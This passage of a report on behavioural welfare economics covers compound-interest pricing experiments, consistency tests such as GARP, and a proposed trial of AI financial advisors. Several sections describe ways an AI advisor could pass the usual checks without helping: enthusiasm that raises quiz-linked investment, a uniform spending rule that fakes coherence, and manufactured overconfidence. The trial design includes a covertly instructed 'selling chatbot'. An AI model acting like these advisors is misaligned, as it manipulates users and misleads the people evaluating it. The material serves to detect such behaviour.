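Errors in both directions had cancelled out in the average. In the control groups, roughly 60% of participants underestimated compound interest, while the rest estimated it correctly or overestimated it. Ambuehl and colleagues found that these differences between people were mostly stable, with participants who underestimated growth in one task tending to underestimate it by similar amounts in the others.

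In Experiment A, the video raised people's prices regardless of what they would have thought about compounding without it. Suppose it raised everyone's price by 14 cents relative to their own benchmark. That would reduce the error only for people who had undervalued the investment by more than 7 cents. Someone who had been 5 cents too low would end up 9 cents too high.

Ambuehl and colleagues compared the distribution of errors with that in the control group and concluded that the lesson with practice raised prices only for people who would otherwise have underestimated compounding. On average, people who took the lesson still priced the investments about 5 cents lower than the simple payments. An analyst who compared average prices would therefore have preferred the video in Experiment A, which left almost no average difference but larger individual errors.

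According to the economists, a shift in the expected direction shows improvement when it does not overshoot and people are similar enough for the average person to represent everyone. Neither condition held in Experiment A.

### Separating substance from rhetoric

The original video mixed instruction with encouragement, which included a remark attributed to Albert Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe, stories of small sums growing into millions, and appeals to be frugal. To separate the effects of instruction and encouragement, Ambuehl and colleagues made two more versions for Experiment A and randomly assigned other participants to them. One version kept only the instruction. The other kept the encouragement and a short introductory explanation of compounding but left out the rule of 72.

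| Video in Experiment A | Test score | Price, complex frame | Price, simple frame | Deliberative competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 39% | 58.9 | 72.3 | −24.4 |
| Substance only | 65% | 63.0 | 72.3 | −22.0 |
| Rhetoric only | 49% | 77.5 | 77.6 | −19.8 |
| Full video | 68% | 73.3 | 72.7 | −22.9 |

The instruction accounts for most of the rise in test scores, and the encouragement accounts for most of the rise in prices. People who saw only the instruction scored almost as well as those who saw the full video, but the effect on their prices was too small to distinguish from chance. Those who saw mainly the encouragement raised their prices at least as much as viewers of the full video, despite learning much less.

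This undermines test scores as a measure of decision quality. Higher scores mean better decisions only if people use what they learned and the lesson doesn't change their choices in some other way. Neither condition held for the full video. Its test also closely matched the lesson, since the rule of 72 leads directly to the answer on four of the five questions, such as how long an investment takes to double at 10% a year.

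Asking people whether they used the rule would not have exposed the problem. Ambuehl and colleagues report that 13% of the control group said they had used the rule of 72 to price the investments, compared with about 77% of those who saw the substance-only video. Those viewers also said they had made explicit calculations in about eight out of ten tasks, compared with six in the control group. Perhaps some of them exaggerated, or did the arithmetic and then set a price that didn't reflect it.

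The economists suggest that people may fail to recognise a textbook principle when a task looks less like a textbook problem. Someone pricing an investment also has to decide how much they mind waiting, which may draw their attention away from the arithmetic. Relative to the rhetoric, the substantive lessons did no better on the easier investments, which doubled exactly once, than on those that doubled two and a half times, so difficulty with the rule itself doesn't seem to be the explanation.

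### Why rhetoric alone scored best

Awkwardly, the rhetoric-only video had the best competence score of the four. The average gap fell from 24.4 to 19.8 cents. If the video had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Ambuehl and colleagues attribute the improvement to a nudge that happened to help slightly, rather than to better understanding.

That account is plausible. Most people in the control group undervalued the investments, so raising everyone's valuations could reduce the average error even if it made some people's errors larger. But the experiment doesn't rule out learning, because the rhetoric-only video contained a worked example of compounding and raised test scores by 10 percentage points. The substance-only video contained the same explanation and barely changed prices, so the explanation was probably not enough by itself. Encouragement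 may have made people more willing to apply it. To test this, the economists would have needed a version with no explanation.

The result is also fairly weak statistically. It is one of three comparisons with the control group, and a standard correction for this would raise the 3% to about 9%. The improvement was not statistically significant when Ambuehl and colleagues squared the gaps instead of taking their absolute size. The rhetoric-only video also did not do significantly better than the full one.

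Even so, the result shows a limit of deliberative competence, which measures how close people's two prices are, regardless of how they arrived at them. A push that happens to suit most of the people in an experiment improves their average score. The same push could make matters worse among people who already overvalue an investment, such as savers excited by a fund that has just had a very good year.

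An AI advisor that combines correct explanations with enthusiasm for investing could pass both of the usual checks for unrelated reasons. The explanations would raise users' quiz scores, and the enthusiasm would lead them to invest more. An evaluator might reasonably conclude that users invested more because of what they had learned, when the advisor had persuaded people to invest more whether they were investing too little or too much. To detect this, the evaluator needs to examine the distribution of errors as well as their average size.

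### Advice from another student

Ambuehl and Bernheim, with Fulya Ersoy and Donna Harris, also used the measure to study advice between people. Their experiment resembles a conversation with an AI advisor more than a video does, because participants could ask questions and then make their own decisions. The participants were undergraduates at the University of Birmingham, and sessions ran from autumn 2015 to spring 2016.

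The main analysis by Ambuehl and colleagues covers 263 students. Each first priced some investments alone. Most then discussed six similar investments face to face with a randomly chosen partner, for a recommended 15 minutes, while 75 students studied the same six alone. Afterwards, everyone priced another set of investments in private. The students who worked alone also expected to discuss the investments with someone, and did so after their last decision. This kept the prospect of a conversation from affecting the comparison.

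Before the conversations, the average gap was 26 pence per pound. Talking to a partner reduced it by 6.6 pence more than studying alone did, about a quarter of the initial gap. The benefit was almost the same for investments the pair had discussed (6.8 pence) and for new ones (6.5 pence), so students seem to have learned something general about compounding rather than just picked up answers.

The economists calculated that the average gap would have grown by nearly 11 pence if each student had copied their partner's prices for the investments they discussed. Copying can fail because a partner may misunderstand compound interest. Even a partner who understands it perfectly may be more or less willing than the student to wait for money, so the right price for one can be wrong for the other.

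The weaker students gained most, and they gained more from each other than from stronger partners. For students in the bottom half on an earlier set of problems, talking to another bottom-half student reduced the gap by 16.4 pence, compared with 8.3 pence with a top-half partner. This difference is only weakly significant, but it is much clearer when the economists use simple-frame prices from the start of the experiment as the benchmark. Students in the top half showed no detectable gain with either kind of partner, perhaps because they had little left to learn.

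Recordings of the conversations suggest a reason. Partners with similar skills talked for about ten minutes on average, compared with eight for mismatched pairs, and more often remarked on what they had in common. In one conversation, a student explained compounding as a pie that gains more slices each day. Their partner later said they had just learned more maths than ever before.

In another part of the experiment, 89 students talked to a partner who had just taken the compound-interest lesson with practice and feedback. The lesson improved the partners' own decisions. It has now helped two quite different groups, although the two research teams overlap. But talking to a trained partner helped no more overall than talking to an untrained one. It reduced the gap by 9.9 pence on investments the pair had discussed and by 4.7 pence on new ones, though the second reduction could be due to chance.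 Pairs with a trained partner spent more of their time on the rule of 72 and less on how compound interest works.

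## Other tests of decision quality and what consistency leaves out

The two-price measure works only if the analyst can describe an instrument plainly enough for people to understand what it leads to. That is easy for "$20 in 36 days" and hard for a health plan or a whole portfolio. Researchers who can't write such a description instead check whether people avoid options that are bad for everyone, whether a person's choices are consistent with each other, whether the person keeps those choices when challenged, or how far the choices are from an answer worked out separately. An advisor can do well on any of these tests without having helped.

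### Dominated options

A dominated option leaves the chooser worse off than an alternative in every possible outcome. If two funds hold the same shares, the one with the higher fee returns less whether the market rises or falls. An analyst can call buying it a mistake without knowing how patient or cautious the buyer is, provided the funds don't differ in something else the buyer cares about, such as service.

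Even economists who reject most attempts to label choices as mistakes accept that people can err by paying more than they need to for the same product. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses energy companies that sell the same product at different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, consumers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that people would rather pay less for the same electricity, but they see no similar basis for ranking an apple against a Mars bar. The analyst still has to know how much electricity each household uses, because a tariff with a high fixed charge may be the cheapest for a large family and the most expensive for someone who is rarely home.

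Dominance is useful for catching advisors built to sell, because an experimenter can put a dominated fund on the menu and count how many people buy it. But most real menus contain no dominated option, and avoiding one settles little about which of the remaining options to choose. For example, a worker who raises their savings rate from 3% to 6% gives up spending now for money later, so neither rate dominates the other.

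### Whether choices fit together

A second approach is to collect many choices from one person and ask whether any stable preference could explain them all. In the usual task, the person divides a budget between two goods, and the prices change from round to round. Suppose someone has $10 to spend each time:

| Round | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
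| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In round 1, the person could have bought (4, 2) and had $2 left for more of either good. They bought (2, 4) instead, so they apparently prefer it. In round 2, they could have bought (2, 4) and had $2 left, but they chose (4, 2). Unless their tastes changed between rounds, these choices conflict.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to any number of goods and rounds. Let $x_t$ be the bundle bought at prices $p_t$. The choice directly reveals a preference for $x_t$ over another bundle $x_s$ if the person could have afforded $x_s$ at the time:

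$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$$

Preferences can also form a chain, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C counts as preferring A to C. GARP requires that whenever the choices reveal a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$, directly or through a chain,

$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

In other words, the person must not have bought the other bundle when the preferred one was cheaper. The example breaks this rule because the person bought the other bundle for $10 when the preferred one cost $8.

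The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes testing AI systems this way, emphasizes the implication that once a set of choices passes, no further test of the same data can show that the chooser was irrational in this sense. An analyst can therefore check only for coherence without knowing, or assuming, more about what the person wants.

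Real people nearly always slip somewhere in a long series of choices, so researchers usually report a score rather than a pass or fail. The efficiency index, also known as the Afriat index or CCEI, shows how far one would have to shrink the budgets before the conflicts disappeared. At efficiency level $e$, the analyst counts a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$ only if

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t \cdot x_t)$$

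In the example this becomes $8 \le 10e$, which is false for any $e$ below 0.8, so neither comparison counts. Above 0.8 both count and they conflict, so the index is 0.8. A common but rather loose interpretation is that the person wastes up to 20% of the budget.

Another way to measure the conflict is to imagine a trader exploiting it. The trader buys (2, 4) at round 2 prices for $8 and sells it to the person at round 1 prices for $10, then buys (4, 2) at round 1 prices for $8 and sells it to the person at round 2 prices for $10. The profit is $4 on sales of $20, again 20%.

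Andrews points out that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when choices conflict. Suppose the person had $11 in round 2 and bought (4, 3). At round 1 prices that bundle costs exactly $10, so choosing (2, 4) in round 1 reveals that (2, 4) is at least as good. Round 2 reveals that (4, 3) is better, since (2, 4) would have cost only $8. But if the analyst shrinks the round 1 budget by even a cent, the first comparison no longer holds and the conflict disappears. Such exact ties almost never occur when prices are drawn at random. Measures based on the trader's profit don't have this problem, though they can jump when a person's choices change only slightly.

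### Coherent and still mistaken

Someone can be perfectly consistent and still choose dominated options. Suppose the two goods are accounts, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. A person who puts everything into the second account in every round satisfies GARP, because they act exactly like someone who values only that account. But when the second account costs twice as much as the first, putting the same money into the first would give them a 50% chance of twice the payout, instead of a 50% chance of the smaller one.

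Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, measured how common this kind of problem is. Participants in California laboratories divided a budget among three accounts, each equally likely to pay out, in 50 rounds with different prices. When only coherence was tested, 63.1% had an efficiency index above 0.95. The economists then required choices to respect a version of dominance designed for gambles, in which one gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching some. Only 28.0% of participants scored above 0.95 on this combined test, and nobody had a perfect score. So more than half of the people who scored above 0.95 on coherence were making choices that would be mistakes under almost any theory of risk.

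### Laboratory scores and supermarket scores

Economists have often treated the efficiency index as a measure of a general ability to decide well, and some have linked higher scores to greater wealth. If it does measure a general ability, people who score well on one kind of choice should score well on others.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of what 1,055 regular shoppers spent on meat and vegetables in each of 24 months. The same shoppers then made 22 choices for real money between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. The average index was almost identical for the accounts (0.941) and the groceries (0.946). But each person's two scores were essentially uncorrelated, and three other measures of coherence gave the same result.

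To test whether risk and food are just different kinds of choice, Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three experimental tasks, which involved risk, sharing money with a stranger, and dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. Scores on these tasks were somewhat correlated (0.25 to 0.41). In the supermarket data, however, correlations were weak even between scores for different pairs of food categories (−0.05 to 0.17) and between scores for different pairs of years (0.11 to 0.19).

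One reason may be that the supermarket scores contain little information. Chen and colleagues randomly reshuffled each person's spending shares across their own budgets and tested whether the real choices were more coherent than the reshuffled ones. At the usual 5% significance level, the real choices were more coherent for 77% of people in the risk task but only 23% in the supermarket, so many shoppers could have scored close to 0.946 by chance. Two years of shopping also include changes of season, special offers and perhaps changes in taste, and an apparent conflict caused by any of these isn't really a mistake. When Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about what preferences look like, the correlations within the supermarket data rose, but there was still no link between the laboratory and the supermarket.

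This makes it risky to generalize from experiments with AI advisors. An advisor that raises people's scores in an investment game may not improve their grocery shopping, and there is little reason to assume it would improve their pension choices.

### An advisor can supply the coherence

A more serious problem is that an advisor can produce coherence without knowing anything about its users. Suppose it tells everybody to spend equal sums on each good. With $10 and prices of (1, 2), the user buys (5, 2.5), and with prices of (2, 1) they buy (2.5, 5). The second bundle would have cost $12.50 in round 1, which was more than they had, so nothing conflicts. The same holds at any prices, because equal spending is what this maximization recommends:

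$$\max\ \tfrac12 \ln x_1 + \tfrac12 \ln x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_1x_1 = p_2x_2 = \tfrac{w}{2}$$

Every user who follows the rule gets a perfect efficiency index, including the person who scored 0.8 on their own and a vegetarian who spends half the food budget on meat.

The cost is easy to calculate when the goods are accounts and a coin toss decides which one pays $1 for each unit held. Take prices of (1, 2) and two people with different aims:

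| What the person wants | Best purchase | Result | Result with equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest average payout | (10, 0) | $5.00 on average | $3.75 on average |
| The highest guaranteed payout | (3.33, 3.33) | $3.33 for certain | $2.50 at worst |

Both people lose a quarter of what they care about, and both look perfectly rational. Adding the dominance test would not expose the problem, because someone who spends equal sums on the two accounts always holds more of the cheaper one. A test for expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, would not expose it either, because the expression above is an expected utility with even odds.

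People also adopt such rules without an advisor. Chen and colleagues cite research in which participants whose choices looked consistent with maximizing utility were often following simple rules that resembled it. In Bernheim's example, Norma decides always to take apples over pears, which saves her from thinking about it each time. That rule may serve her well, because she based it on what she usually likes. If she had taken it from a chatbot, her consistency would be evidence about the chatbot.

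Andrews makes the same point about AI systems, writing that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior". A system could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and aims. Incoherence is still a useful warning, since a person whose choices conflict must be getting something wrong or have changed their mind. But a perfect score means little once an advisor has been involved. The two-price measure has a similar weakness if the advisor coaches users on both prices. An experimenter can limit this by collecting the simple-frame prices before the conversation.

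### Whether a choice survives a challenge

Ludwig and colleagues propose a test designed for AI advisors. After people use the advisor and make a decision, researchers present a small random sample of them with other suggestions, other framings of the decision, or attempts at persuasion. If a person's decision doesn't change, the researchers might "in some circumstances" assume that it is what the person would choose at reflective equilibrium, after full consideration.

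This test is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer or write a plain description of every consequence. A company could also run it inside a working product and compare users of two versions of an advisor.

A decision can be stable for bad reasons. A user who thinks their employer's shares can't fall will stick with them however many counter-arguments they see. Another user may stick with a decision because they have stopped reading. An advisor that makes people overconfident would also make them less likely to change their minds, which would improve its result on a consistency test.

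*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisors. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the average amount people chose to give. Perhaps they already had settled views about giving to charity, which would be a good reason for their choices to stay the same. But the average could also stay the same if the conversations were bland, if people refused to reconsider, or if some decided to give more and others less.

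Changing one's mind can also be a sign of reflection. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants, with money at stake, which general principles they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a principle they had said they wanted to follow, they could reconsider, and many revised the choice to fit the principle. Someone who only counted changed decisions would consider these people unstable, even though they had moved towards a standard they had endorsed.

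This suggests a better version of the stability test, which challenges users with something they have already said. If a retirement saver told the advisor that they could not bear to lose a tenth of their money, and then chose a fund made up entirely of shares, they would see the statement and the choice side by side. Even so, some people may revise a choice because they think the researcher wants them to, and others might reasonably keep the choice and abandon what they said earlier.

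### Frames that carry information

Stability tests and comparisons between frames both assume that a new description gives the person no new information, but it often does. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) is about this problem. For example, an employer might enrol new workers in its pension at 6% of pay unless they choose otherwise. The default leaves everyone's options unchanged, but a new worker may reasonably infer that the employer thinks 6% suits most of its staff. If that is correct, following the default is a sensible use of evidence. A worker who would choose the same rate under any default is more consistent but ignores useful information.

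An analyst can sometimes rank frames by how much information they carry, even without knowing what people want. Suppose a user must choose between two insurance plans, each equally likely to be the better one for them, and that choosing the better plan saves $200. One display flags the better plan 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. A user who follows the flag saves $180 on average with the first display and $120 with the second.

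Blackwell's theorem, a result from statistics, extends this beyond a single sum of money. If adding noise to one signal could produce another, everyone who maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the first signal, whatever they want. The theorem applies here because reversing the better flag at random 37.5% of the time would turn it into the worse flag.

The same reasoning could rank AI advisors, but only if users know how reliable each one is. If people believe a sales-driven advisor is impartial, they may do worse with it than with no advice. The analyst therefore needs to find out what users thought a recommendation meant, just as Bernheim asks for evidence about what people understood before calling a choice mistaken.

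### Distance from an outside standard

Analysts can avoid these questions about consistency by working out the right answer themselves. This is straightforward for factual matters, such as the total cost of a loan or which electricity tariff is cheapest for a household. They can then measure the error in money, which is more informative than a count of dominated choices.

For decisions such as how much to save, researchers may use a life-cycle model. This is a mathematical model that calculates how a person should spread their spending over a lifetime, given their income and preferences. A very simple version shows how much depends on the preferences. Someone earns $100 while working and nothing in retirement, and savings earn no interest. They choose spending $c_1$ now and $c_2$ later to maximize

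$$\ln c_1 + b \ln c_2$$

where $b$ is the weight they give to later life. The best amount to save is

$$\frac{100\,b}{1+b}$$

which is $50 if $b$ is 1 and about $33 if $b$ is 0.5. Now imagine that an advisor persuades a worker to save $45 instead of $35. If the analyst assumes that $b$ is 1, the worker's error falls from $15 to $5. If the analyst assumes 0.5, it rises from about $2 to about $12. Whether the advisor passes depends on a number that the analyst supplied.

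Researchers can try to estimate $b$ from the worker's own choices, but any mistakes in those choices then become part of the standard. Even a detailed model that includes taxes, interest and the risk of losing a job will usually leave out personal aims, such as saving for a child's college or visiting ageing parents. An outside standard is therefore strongest where nearly everybody wants the same thing, such as cheaper electricity.

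### Is there a true preference to find?

Some of these methods, particularly reflective equilibrium, seem to assume that each person has a settled preference that they would express if nothing got in the way. Infante and colleagues deny that this is generally true. They criticize what the philosopher Daniel Hausman named preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without errors of reasoning. In the critics' view, this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, though no psychological theory explains where the inner agent's preferences would come from.

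In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others received the mug and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference in wording hardly seems a good reason to value the mug twice as highly. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

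Infante and colleagues argue that careful reasoning might not settle the matter. In their thought experiment, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a version of Joe called SuperReasoner, who has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. There may still be no fact about how to weigh pleasure against health. If there isn't, SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe, could follow an inclination towards whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. Even if a rational person must always have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner might have to invent one, which would reveal nothing about Joe.

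Defenders of purification can point out that people often see their own behavior as mistaken. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2025), Hausman agrees that being given a mug should not double its value to someone, and recognizes similar foibles of his own, such as eating too much or commenting too harshly on a student's essay. The revisions that Nielsen and Rehbeck observed are also consistent with this. But recognizing a mistake is not enough to set a price for the mug. The critics acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

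Bernheim does without true preferences. In the 2016 article, Bernheim calls them fictions that may be useful in models but that nobody should take literally. Roughly consistent choices may only show that a person weighs things up in a similar way each time. When well-informed choices disagree, the analyst accepts a range of values, which for the mug might run from $3 to $7. Ludwig and colleagues cite Bernheim's later work, *What Is a Mistake?* (2025), as one of the few to address the problem of changing behavior without knowing whether people are better off.

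*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two principles. The first is that what is good for a person should not depend on irrelevant features of the context, and the second is that the person's own choices should be the final authority. Bernheim essentially keeps the second, with an exception for misinformed choices, and reaches less definite conclusions as a result.

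That limitation seems acceptable for the compound-interest experiments. The person who would pay $11 for an investment and $15 for "$20 in 36 days" might offer anything from $13 to $17 if the same payment were described in other, equally clear ways. The misunderstanding could then cost them between $2 and $6 rather than exactly $4, but it is still a misunderstanding. An advisor that raises their price from $11 to $13 by explaining compound interest has helped. If it persuades them to offer $16 instead of $13, we can't tell from their choices whether that is an improvement.

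The objection is stronger against the idea that a person has a single best choice at reflective equilibrium. Suppose an advisor corrects no factual error but persuades a worker to care more about a comfortable retirement. Neither Bernheim's method nor a stability test can establish that the new savings rate is closer to what the worker wanted, because the worker may have had no definite preference before the conversation.

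Since the measures fail in different ways, an evaluator can make an advisor's results harder to fake by using several of them together:

| Yardstick | What the analyst needs | How an advisor could do well without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two prices | A simple frame that people understand | Coach users to give the same price for both descriptions |
| Avoiding dominated options | A menu with an option that is worse for everyone | Steer users to another option that doesn't suit them |
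| Coherence of budget choices | Many choices at varied prices, and stable tastes | Give everyone the same spending rule |
| Stability under challenge | Challenges that add no new information | Make users overconfident |
| Distance from an outside standard | A correct answer, or a model with assumed preferences | Push everyone towards the model's answer |

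## How to design an experiment with an AI advisor

As of December 2026, no published or preregistered study appears to apply paired valuations to advice from an AI system. The closest precedent is the Birmingham experiment, in which Ambuehl and colleagues had students advise each other about compound interest. Studies of chatbots have used other measures. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two funds, one of which dominated the other. In *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, Aamodt et al. (2025) registered a trial of whether ChatGPT makes investors less prone to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The following design is therefore a proposal, though other experimenters have tried most of its parts.

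### Participants and investments

The participants need to have something to learn. In Birmingham, a quarter of the students had average gaps of 4 pence per pound or less before anyone advised them. Ambuehl and colleagues ran their original experiments on Mechanical Turk mainly because its typical user understands compound interest poorly. A trial of an AI advisor could recruit adults from a similar website and use a short test to make sure that enough of them struggle with the subject.

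Participants price each investment under a complex and a simple description, as in the original experiments, but the simple description should state the payout exactly. The original experimenters rounded payouts, describing an investment that grew to $15.16 as "$14 in 72 days", and adjusted for the differences in their analysis. Rounding matters more when a chatbot is available, because it will calculate the exact sum. Someone who values a future dollar at 75 cents would offer $10.50 for the $14 in the simple description and $11.37 for the $15.16 the chatbot calculates. The difference would look like an error of 6 cents per dollar, almost as large as the improvement from the lesson with practice.

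The experiment should also include some investments that people tend to undervalue and others that they tend to overvalue. Most people undervalue compound growth, so an advisor that just praised investing would score well. To prevent this, half the investments could carry a fee that is easy to overlook. For example, $10 that grows by 2% a day for 36 days, minus an exit fee of a quarter of the final balance, pays $15.30. People who forget the fee will offer too much. A pilot study would show whether enough people make this mistake.

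### Five groups

A computer assigns each participant at random to one of five groups:

| Group | Help available | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Time to study the investments alone | Shows how much people improve through practice |
| Calculator | A calculator that handles exponents | Shows whether arithmetic is the main obstacle |
| Neutral chatbot | A chatbot instructed to explain and answer questions | The advisor under test |
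| Human advisor | A text chat with another participant | Shows what people could get from each other |
| Selling chatbot | The same model with a hidden instruction to raise what users will pay | Shows whether the measure can detect persuasion |

The people who work alone should expect a conversation and have it after their last decision, as in the Birmingham experiment. In a preliminary version of that experiment, students who did not expect to talk to anyone generally made worse decisions, presumably because they had less reason to prepare.

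Without the calculator group, the chatbot might get credit for arithmetic that any phone can do. A calculator only helps people who know what to enter, so if the chatbot group does better than the calculator group, the difference comes from the chatbot setting up the problem or explaining it. A search engine would be another useful comparison. *The Double-Edged Mind*, an investment experiment with 374 people, gave some participants a chatbot, some a keyword search engine and some neither.

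Before the trial, the experimenter should check that the neutral chatbot can do the task. Greubel and colleagues asked their model to pick the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts, and it was right 99% of the time. Even a good model can be unhelpful to a user who asks the wrong question. Aamodt et al. planned for this by giving one group an open ChatGPT window and another group one with prewritten prompts. Splitting the chatbot group the same way would show how much better people do when they don't have to work out what to ask.

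The human advisors will cause the most practical trouble. Greubel and colleagues had to match investors and advisors live. They excluded 498 of their 4,198 recruits for failing comprehension questions or not finishing, and they attribute many of these exclusions to people giving up while waiting for a partner. Participants may also doubt that their advisor is human. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, only 64% of those who talked to a person believed their advisor was human, although the researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception.

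The same experiment shows why differences between human and AI advice are hard to interpret. The chatbot wrote 525 words per conversation on average and the human advisors wrote about 65, so a difference in decisions could come from the source, the content or the amount of text. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) separates some of these causes by keeping the facts and the recommendation fixed while varying the style and the stated source. But its 285 participants only rated advice about imagined situations, so it can't show what they would have done with their own money.

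The experimenter should forbid the selling chatbot from misstating figures, which makes it similar to the rhetoric-only video that raised prices without teaching people much. Afterwards, the experimenter should tell the chatbot's users about the hidden instruction and reimburse them for any money they lost because of it.

### What participants do

1. Everyone prices the simple descriptions and a first set of complex ones, without help.
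2. Participants price a second set of complex descriptions with their group's help at hand.
3. The experimenter removes the help, and participants price a third set of complex descriptions.
4. Participants price the simple descriptions again, take a short quiz and answer questions about their use of AI.

The Birmingham experimenters varied the simple payouts slightly between stages, for example from 26 tokens to 25 to 24, to avoid asking identical questions. Expressing the prices in cents per dollar of payout makes them comparable.

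The experiment can keep the original choice lists and still pay out one randomly selected choice. Participants gain nothing by understating a price, because the sums on the list are fixed in advance and any choice might be the one paid out.

People also need to trust that later payments will arrive. The original experiments opened with a video in which Bernheim personally vouched for this.

The trial should also include a type of question from Birmingham, in which people choose between an investment and a fixed sum paid on the same date. Patience doesn't affect this choice, so the right answer is the same for everyone. If a chatbot user gets these questions right but still prices the investments badly, the user knows what the investments pay but isn't applying that knowledge, which is a different problem from bad advice.

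### An anchor from before the advice

An AI advisor can change the prices a person gives for both the simple and the complex description of an investment. Suppose someone values a plainly described future dollar at 75 cents. The chatbot recommends paying 90 cents for any dollar due within two months and calculates the prices. The user follows the recommendation under both descriptions, so the gap between the two prices disappears. The analyst should therefore compare the advised price for the complex description with the price the same person gave for the simple description before any advice. In this example, the difference is 15 cents. The analyst then averages these differences over all the investments.

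The anchor can also mislead. In the earlier example, the conversation only made someone feel better about waiting, which raised their simple-frame price from $15 to $18 and their complex-frame price from $11 to $13.20. Compared with the original $15, the gap falls from $4 to $1.80, so the advisor seems to have improved their understanding.

This is why participants price the simple descriptions again at the end. The correction for shifts in simple-frame prices rightly shows no improvement here, but the chatbot that recommended 90 cents for everything would get a perfect score under it. The analyst should only conclude that people understand the investments better if both measures improve.

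In Birmingham, the choice of benchmark hardly changed the average benefit of talking to a partner, which was 6.8 pence with the prices from the start of the experiment and 6.6 pence with the later ones. A persuasive chatbot may have more influence than a partner on how people feel about waiting. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. It would be worth asking for the simple-frame prices again a week later. If the prices have stayed at the new level, the person may have changed their mind.

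### With the chatbot and after it

A chatbot can simplify a complex description of an investment by calculating the payout. This helps the user while the chatbot is available, but it may not make them better at valuing the next investment alone. The trial therefore uses the second set of prices to measure assisted competence and the third to measure retained competence.

Suppose people in the no-help group have average gaps of 23 cents in the second set and 22 in the third. Users of a chatbot that just gives answers have average gaps of 6 cents in the second set, when they have the chatbot, and 24 in the third, when they don't. For users of a chatbot that makes them work through an example, the gaps are 13 and 14 cents. The first chatbot is better for somebody who will have it on their phone whenever they invest, while the second is better for somebody who will have to respond to a salesperson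 without help.

The investments in the third set need new interest rates and durations, or people could do well by remembering answers. The analyst should also compare chatbot users with the no-help group at this stage. If the chatbot users do worse, it may be because the no-help group spent the second stage practising.

### Answers that change between runs

Two users who ask a chatbot the same question can get different answers, and a company may update its model halfway through a trial. The experimenter should use a fixed version of the model and save its instructions, its settings and every message.

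After the trial, the experimenter can send each user's opening message to the model again, perhaps 20 times, and record how often it gives the right payout. This shows whether the participants got typical advice or were lucky. It works only for opening messages, because a user's later messages depended on the answers they received. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a similar method with 60 standard opening messages to compare their chatbot with 102 other models on the market from 17 companies.

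Researchers need to read the conversations to know what a model advised, because its advice to participants can differ from its answers when questioned on its own. In the charitable-giving experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide £97, and it gave everything to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested giving an average of about £37.

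For each conversation about an investment, a coder should record whether the chatbot stated the right payout, whether it recommended a price, and whether the user then chose that price. With these records and the gap, researchers can separately measure the quality of the advice, people's willingness to follow it, and its effect on their decisions. The charity researchers had another model code all their conversations, while a research assistant independently coded a tenth. They dropped five items on which the model and the research assistant did not agree well enough.

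### Secret use of chatbots

Participants in the no-help group can open a chatbot on their phones. If 30% of them do, and it helps them as much as it helps the chatbot group, a true effect of 7 cents will be measured as about 4.9 cents. The trial would then need about twice as many people to detect the effect.

The original experiments allowed outside help, and roughly a quarter of participants in Experiment A and under 8% in Experiment B said they used it on the quiz. But both took place before ChatGPT existed.

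Recent studies have tried to stop participants from using AI. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) excluded people suspected of using it, based on a text detector and telemetry (a record of participants' behavior on the page). *Deflecting the Value Compass* disabled pasting in the box where people wrote. Text detectors and pasting restrictions help little here, because participants price an investment by clicking on a list rather than writing, and anyone can photograph the screen to show it to an AI.

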